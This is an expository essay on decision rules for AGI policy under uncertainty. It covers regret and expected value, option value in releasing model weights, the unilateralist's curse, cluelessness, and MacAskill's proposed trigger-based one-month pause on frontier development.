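*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments list many possible AI crises and the resources each would require. Since governments couldn't afford everything, they should favour resources that would be useful in many futures or would cheaply protect against the worst ones. This is a sensible way to prepare for a crisis, but many choices about AGI meet neither criterion. A worldwide halt, for instance, would sacrifice a great deal if alignment turned out to be easy.

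To compare a national project with a halt in this way, analysts would need a model of how rival governments react and how quickly alignment research advances. Running it thousands of times would show how much the assumptions matter but wouldn't correct a mistake built into the model.

### Who decides which futures count?

One objection is that the result can depend on which situations the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth column to the original table for an engineered pandemic that only AGI could stop in time. Continuing scores 80 there, the national project 75 and slow development 20. The maximum regret for slow development rises from 25 to 60, so the national project now has the smallest maximum regret, at 35. The worst-case rule still favours slow development, whose lowest score is now 20.

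*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) acknowledges that decision theory doesn't settle which situations belong in the table. If analysts leave out a real possibility, they may wrongly reject an option as dominated. If they include unrealistic possibilities, they may keep options they should have rejected.

Lempert and colleagues agree that a small set of hand-picked scenarios can look arbitrary or biased, so they simulate a great many futures first and use the results to identify which conditions matter. This makes it harder to choose scenarios that favour a particular plan, but someone still has to choose the model and decide how far each assumption can vary.

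Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each situation a number from 0 to 1, which they call its degree of membership, instead of simply including or excluding it. Zero means the situation is impossible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one, so analysts can revise one without adjusting the rest.

In the example, we could give the pandemic a membership of 0.5 and the other situations full membership. Multiplying each regret by its membership reduces slow development's regret in the pandemic from 60 to 30. That is below the national project's 35, so slow development is the better choice. The national project is better only if the pandemic's membership is above about 0.58.

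Weighting works less well with the worst-case rule. Dominitz and Manski find that the weighted version often violates conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. This may be because weighting can make a good outcome look bad merely because it is implausible. In the table, giving easy alignment a membership of 0.05 would shrink continuing's score from 90 to 4.5, so an excellent outcome would look like a disaster.

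They also allow for situations that nobody has thought of, by setting limits on how good or bad the results could be. People still have to use judgement to choose the limits and the membership numbers, but it's easier to argue about whether a pandemic should get 0.4 or 0.7 than about whether it belongs in the table at all.

### Ignoring how likely things are

The worst-case and regret rules can also give far too much weight to unlikely dangers. In the original table, both would select slow development even if everyone agreed that alignment had only a 1% chance of being hard. If it also had a 30% chance of being moderate and a 69% chance of being easy, the expected value of slow development would be more than 14 points lower than that of continuing.

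One reply is that these rules are for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. If everyone accepted the 1% figure, there would be much less reason to use them. This is fair, but the evidence will often fall between these two cases. People may be unable to agree on a precise number and still have good reason to think that something is very unlikely.

Robust decision making handles such cases better because it can use probabilities without relying on a single estimate. RAND's work on terrorism insurance is an example. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew this guarantee, and one of the main questions was whether it saved taxpayers money.

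RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most. One was how the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses compared with a leading risk firm's estimate. The other was how much Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption about these payments reversed that conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND's analysts could show that the case against the guarantee depended on one implausible assumption without having to predict what a future Congress would do.

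### Couldn't we just estimate the probabilities?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that we can always assign some probability, even if it's only a guess. If we have no idea how hard alignment is, we can treat its three levels of difficulty as equally likely. The expected values are then 48.3 for continuing, 50 for the national project and 56 for slow development.

But the recommendation depends on how we divide up the possibilities, so it can change even when we have learned nothing new about AI. Suppose we split easy alignment into two cases, one where current methods work unchanged and one where they need minor adjustments, with the same scores in both. If we treat all four cases as equally likely, easy alignment now has a probability of 50%. The expected score of continuing rises to 58.75, narrowly beating slow development at 58.25.

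A Bayesian can reply that we should treat the cases as equally likely only if the evidence for them is equally strong, which it hardly ever is. We also have to act whether or not we write a number down. If a government accepts the scores and the 30% chance of moderate alignment, and slows AI down to maximize expected value, it is acting as if hard alignment has at least a 23% chance. It would be more honest to state that number, since other people could then challenge it.

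This seems right, but it doesn't mean the government should rely on one number. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 10% to 50%, reporting 30% would hide that the best choice changes within that range. It would be better to calculate expected value across the whole range, see where the best choice changes, and then use regret to measure how bad each mistake would be. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise using AGI forecasts to organise scenarios rather than to find the best plan for a single predicted date. They also warn against planning mainly for futures that seem comfortable.

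### When the disagreement is about values

When people disagree about values, a government may be unsure which moral view is right, a problem philosophers call moral uncertainty. The government could give each view a probability and calculate expected value as before, but the views may not measure value on the same scale. In the earlier illustration based on Bostrom's timing models, the best wait was 9.5 years for people alive today and 39 years for humanity's survival. Nobody knows how to compare the years of life lost by waiting longer with the reduced chance of survival from waiting less. If the view that favours the longer wait counts trillions of future lives, it could outweigh the other even if it is probably wrong. A compromise avoids some of this difficulty. Under the same assumptions, a 20-year wait puts life expectancy for people alive today about 10% below its maximum and humanity's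 chance of survival about 4% below its maximum. That wait isn't the best under either view, but under each it is better than the wait the other view favours.

We also don't know whose interests count, since some AI systems might be able to suffer. A common proposal is to take inexpensive precautions for any AI that has a significant probability of being sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that researchers disagree about which signs indicate consciousness, and about whether those signs indicate it in AI. So we may not be able to tell which systems qualify.

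## Waiting to learn and keeping options open

Expected value, regret and the other decision rules take people's uncertainty as given. A government that doesn't know how hard alignment is could also try to find out before committing to a path, or prefer steps it can reverse. Both have drawbacks, because research takes time and rivals may not wait for the results.

### When research is worth its price

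Suppose a government must either let AI development continue as it is now or slow it down. It thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. The 30% figure is invented.

| Option | Alignment is easy (70%) | Alignment is hard (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 90 | 5 | 64.5 |
| Slow down | 65 | 45 | 59 |

Based on this information, the government should continue. If research could show for certain how hard alignment is, the government would continue in the easy case and slow down in the hard one. Its expected score would then be 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 45 = 76.5. That is 12 points more than it can expect without the research, so it should give up at most 12 points for the research.

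Real research is less reliable. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. A government that slows down only after a warning has an expected score of about 72.4, so the test adds nearly 8 points. If waiting for the result would lower the score by more than that, through lost benefits or a lost lead, the government should decide without it.

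A weaker test might give a warning 50% of the time if alignment is hard and 40% of the time if it is easy. A warning would then raise the chance of hard alignment from 30% to 35%. But slowing down is the better choice only if that chance is above about 38%, so the government would continue whatever the result. The test therefore has no value for this decision, even though it provides some evidence about alignment. Even an excellent test would have no value if the government had already decided to ignore the result.

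People can learn some things only by acting. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models people who are unsure how their actions cause outcomes. Those who look ahead sometimes accept a worse result now because they learn something from it that they can use later. Bostrom's case for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing is similar, since researchers would learn the most from the real system. But what they learn is useful only if people survive and can still change course.

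### Steps that nobody can take back

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a wild area if nobody can reverse the damage. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. If people expect to learn more about the valley's value, leaving it alone lets them use what they learn. A small expected gain therefore isn't enough to justify the dam, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

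Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example in AI of a choice that can't be reversed. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company can't recall their copies.

Suppose a company thinks publishing its model has a 75% chance of doing more good than harm, and will know for certain in a year. The scores are again invented.

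| Option | Model proves safe to publish (75%) | Model proves dangerous (25%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −20 | 2.5 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 9 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Publish now and recall every copy in a year if dangerous | 10 | −2 | 7 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, because 2.5 is more than zero, but waiting is better than both. The last row assumes that the company could recall every copy, which is impossible with weights. Publishing immediately would then narrowly beat waiting, so waiting is better only because publication is irreversible.

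Waiting helps here only because the company learns something. If it learned nothing during the year and published anyway, its expected score would be 1.75, lower than if it had published immediately.

### When waiting closes options

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that someone who waits will still have the same choices later, but a developer in a race may not. Each month it waits shortens its lead by a month, and once the lead is gone, it cannot pause without falling behind.

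A chance for agreement can disappear too. Governments could wait for clearer evidence of danger before negotiating a halt, but Barnett warns that chips may meanwhile spread to places nobody can monitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A treaty that holds gains 40 points if AI is dangerous, and any treaty loses 10 points if it isn't. A treaty signed now has a 60% chance of holding, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 7 points.

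If governments wait until they know whether AI is dangerous, they avoid signing an unnecessary treaty. But if a treaty signed then would have only a 20% chance of holding, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 40 = 4 points. Signing now is better unless the later treaty would have at least a 35% chance of holding. By signing now, governments would give up some freedom to keep a halt possible.

A badly designed pause can also leave people with worse choices than before. *We're Not Ready* describes a ban that collapses because developers find methods it doesn't cover, or because the public decides that its supporters raised a false alarm. Progress could then be much faster than without the ban, and the international race more intense. If the rules rely on developers' honesty, the people most worried about the risks might leave the field to those who worry less.

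An option that is formally reversible can still have lasting effects. A government can repeal a ban quickly, but regaining the expertise, public trust or lead it lost in the meantime takes longer. These losses are still easier to repair than the harm from a released model that turns out to be catastrophic.

### Openness now and later

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers what happens when developers share their work freely. It deals mainly with source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, since the debate about the weights of large language models came later.

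In the short run, he expects more openness to do good, because more people could use the technology at little cost and researchers would waste less time repeating each other's work. It is less clear whether forcing every company to be open would speed up progress, because companies might invest less if rivals could copy their results.

The long-run effects are more worrying. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs another six months to make a finished AI controllable. It can take the time if it has a long lead, but in a close race, waiting would let someone less careful overtake it. The leader would have the same problem if its safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

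Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI, but Bostrom doubts that having many AIs would keep them all under control. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a catastrophe may also be harder to prevent in a world with many independent powers.

On the other hand, openness lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom suggests that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is. Failures of ability show up constantly in ordinary use.

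Bostrom's view of openness in AI development depends on what is shared. He thinks that developers should share safety techniques, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and governance is generally good. Openness about capabilities helps governments prepare but may intensify the race to develop AI. The case for openness also depends on whose interests count, because faster progress matters more to people alive today than to future generations. However, Bostrom expects openness to speed up progress only modestly.

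A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by sharing its work early and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom thinks this could work, because early discoveries would have spread by then anyway. But a promise is convincing only if it is hard to break. If the developer keeps the option to stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can take its openness as a promise to share advanced AI.

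Publishing weights doesn't solve this problem. It permanently gives away one model but commits the developer to nothing about the next one.

The wider debate over open models is still unsettled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun's view that proprietary AI controlling what everyone reads and sees is considerably more dangerous than the misuse of open models. It also lists unanswered questions for policymakers, including whether open models make oversight easier or harder. LeCun's argument is strongest for models that add little to what is already public, and much weaker for the first open model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

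The benefit of keeping a model's weights private depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the gap is only a few months, keeping the weights private will delay a comparable open model by no more than that. In the example of the company that waits a year, somebody else might publish a similar model first, which would make waiting less valuable but not harmful. A few months could still matter if defenders used the closed model to repair software before attackers had an equally capable one.

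### The unilateralist's curse

One developer can make a dangerous model public even if all the others decide against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such situations lead to too many harmful steps even when everyone means well, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody and is probably mistaken.

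If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If five actors each independently have a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do so in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

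The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. The table shows how four rules would work for the same five actors, assuming that each also has a 20% chance of mistaking a good step for a harmful one.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | Over 99.9% |
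| One actor chosen beforehand | 20% | 80% |
| A majority | 6% | 94% |
| All five together | Under 0.1% | 33% |

A treaty that kept a halt in place until every member agreed to lift it would have the weakness in the last row. The unanimity rule would still make sense if launching too early were much worse than a long delay.

These figures assume that the actors make mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and use similar methods, so they will often be wrong together. Extra companies then add less danger than the formula gives, but a vote also adds less protection. If all five always made the same mistake, every rule in the table would fail 20% of the time.

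Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. In one, the actors share their evidence and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. In another, they distrust their own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. In one of the paper's examples, the expected benefit is zero before anyone has evidence, and each person's estimate has a typical error of 1. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

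Finally, they can defer to a law, an institution or a vote while keeping their own opinions. If a vote is impractical, each can choose to act only if they believe a majority would approve. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

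Each remedy has drawbacks. Sharing evidence can be dangerous if the evidence is itself hazardous, such as instructions for making a virus. Discounting one's own judgement requires guessing how many others could act and how reliable they are. A vote requires deciding who can take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have gained the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can may be biased in its favour. This bias is a problem with leaving the decision to release a model to the leading AI companies, because most people who thought nobody should build such models didn't found companies to build them.

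Conformity can also suppress good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that independent action may have done good in the past because societies were too deferential, and that scientists today may be much less so.

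*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse doesn't apply to people who allow for their own fallibility. This is largely consistent with the original paper, which recommends doing so as one remedy. That remedy helps less with companies that gain from a release, because they have a motive to believe their own optimistic estimates.

The examples of Ellsberg and Asilomar suggest treating disclosure and release differently for AI. A whistleblower who reveals that a company has hidden a danger gives other people a chance to decide how to respond, but someone who publishes the weights of a dangerous model may take that chance away.

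### Effects nobody has thought of

Research and votes can deal only with possibilities that somebody has noticed. Bostrom calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would change the direction of a plan rather than its details. Someone worried about pandemics might want to speed up AI because it could help prevent them, then learn about the alignment problem and want to slow it down. If they then learned that a careless rival was close behind, they might want to speed it up again.

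More such reversals are likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that its list of challenges leaves out those from technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of the challenges. New ideas about ethics or consciousness could also overturn how people think about known challenges.

Some ignorance about the future is harmless. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her causes a delay that slightly changes when other people meet and which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might be a dictator. But not helping is just as likely to produce a dictator, so these possibilities cancel out when we compare expected values.

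Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A charity that distributes bed nets saves children from malaria, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are different in kind, so we can't assume that they balance. She calls this complex cluelessness.

Choices about AGI often have opposing effects. For example, better methods for controlling AI make accidents less likely, but they might also make companies confident enough to move faster. We have no reason to think these effects are equal, and no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

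One response is to use a range of probabilities, such as the 10% to 50% chance that alignment is hard in the earlier comparison of continuing as now, a national project and slow development. If the chance that alignment is moderately hard is still 30%, continuing as now is best at the low end of the range and slow development is best at the high end.

Greaves describes several rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows an option unless another has a higher expected value throughout the range, so it allows all three options here. A strict rule forbids an option if another has a higher expected value anywhere in the range, so it forbids all three. Neither rule gives much help to a government that has to choose one.

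Anthony DiGiovanni drew a more radical conclusion in a 2025 series of posts. He argues that we understand some consequences of our actions only vaguely and have never thought of many others, so we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other based on its consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a post that quotes this conclusion, replies that the most radical interpretations are implausible and that DiGiovanni doesn't specify who "we" are.

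His conclusion still leaves people free to act on promises, fairness or concern for those close to them. He also accepts that familiar, local goals, such as curing a headache, are much easier to judge. But he thinks a government can't avoid the problem just by ignoring the distant future, because the arrival of superintelligence would be so unfamiliar that even its early effects are hard to predict.

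In August 2026 an online competition received 76 essays replying to DiGiovanni. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won by arguing that we can rule out some actions even if we can't rank all of them (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

Among the three policies, for example, a national project doesn't have the highest expected value anywhere in the range, though the permissive rule allows it. A lottery with a 75% chance of continuing and a 25% chance of slow development has a higher expected score than the national project throughout the range. If hard alignment has a 10% chance, the lottery scores 67.35 and the national project 67. If it has a 50% chance, the scores are 39.85 and 39. The government therefore has a reason to reject the national project without knowing which of the other two is better.

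Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argues that support for an action can come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of half the width of each range. In the example, the expected value of continuing is between 35.5 and 69.5, and that of slow development is between 52.9 and 60.9. The result is 4.4 / 21, or about 0.21, which slightly favours slow development. A result of 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlapped.

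The other second-place essay defends basing a choice on the people whose interests we can judge and setting aside those about whom we are clueless. This would let someone distribute bed nets for the sake of the children the nets protect. One judge doubts that this approach helps much in practice, because the nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

The judges, who included DiGiovanni, wrote in *Results* that the essays hadn't changed their minds significantly. One objected that an action can be the best under one reasonable set of probabilities and terrible under another, so Thornley's test gives only weak support to the actions that pass it. Another thought the limits of the ranges were too vague for Vinding's degrees to mean much. These objections are fair if the goal is a confident ranking, but a government that has to choose anyway can still use weak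 support, because it would otherwise have no support for its choice.

Another entry, *The Learning Trap*, used simulated agents to test whether acting on best guesses works better than suspending judgement. In reply, DiGiovanni granted that exploring first and using the lessons later could work well given enough time. But exploring can itself do harm, and we don't know how much time we have, which could be short with AGI.

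*Unintended Consequences* suggests a way to account for surprises without knowing what they will be. Its agents estimate how likely each action is to surprise them, and how well they would do after changing their beliefs. By this reasoning, a gradual policy that a government can change has an advantage over an irreversible one, even if both are equally likely to bring surprises, because the government could still respond. DiGiovanni doubts that flexibility is reliably good, since future leaders might use their options badly. That is possible, but they would at least know more than today's leaders.

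### Plans with agreed triggers

An adaptive plan sets out what people will do now, what they will watch and what would make them change course. Choosing the conditions for changing course in advance matters because people who leave the decision until the time comes can always find a reason to wait a little longer.

Will MacAskill has proposed a plan for when AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed a threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by technical benchmarks and by investment and economic data. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights or commit similar acts of aggression.

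During the month, the delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on problems that few laws cover, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space and the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. They could extend the pause if they needed more time. The month is meant for deciding what to do next, since it is far too short for most of the safety research in Bostrom's timing models.

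MacAskill prefers this to writing all the rules now because governments would know more by then, more leaders would take the danger seriously, and AI could help with the drafting. A month is short enough for a country with a longer lead to accept. The plan limits the danger of waiting by fixing in advance when the wait ends.

The proposal could still fail in several ways. If AI went far beyond human ability within days, the delegates would arrive too late. A leader only weeks ahead might refuse to stop. Stopping would also give rivals an extra month to steal the leader's models. A reader adds that everyone might wait for a sudden acceleration that never comes while the dangers of gradual progress accumulate. Forethought, which published the proposal in January 2026, says it is unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

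The threshold is especially hard to set. MacAskill wants it to be late enough for leaders to see what is coming, but early enough that AI isn't yet a serious threat and no country is far ahead of the rest. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a panel that met today might find that AI was close to the threshold or had already crossed it. Experts could also easily disagree about whether AI had met a vaguely worded threshold, as the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows.

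Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a much lower threshold for reporting a capability than for stopping work, so that leaders hear about a problem while they still have time to think. In her plan for a government project, technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power (which also counts improvements in training methods), and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list.

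Regular reports alone could miss rapid progress. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows almost 80% between quarterly reports. Companies' safety frameworks already contain triggers, but Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that many were vague. Anthropic hadn't yet defined the capabilities that would put a model in its next risk category, and xAI had named its tests without saying which scores would require a response.

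A false alarm under MacAskill's plan would waste about a month, while failing to raise a warranted alarm could lose the last good chance to agree on rules. That is a strong reason to set a low threshold for raising the alarm. But if the panel raised several false alarms, governments might stop listening to it, so the pause would need to cause little enough disruption that it could be repeated.

The United States would also have to keep its promise when breaking it was most tempting. Other countries would lose their seats at the convention if they didn't pause, but the United States, as host, would face no such penalty. MacAskill thinks it would still have reasons to comply, including a lower risk that rivals would steal its models or attack. Those reasons would be weakest for a government that believed it was about to win.
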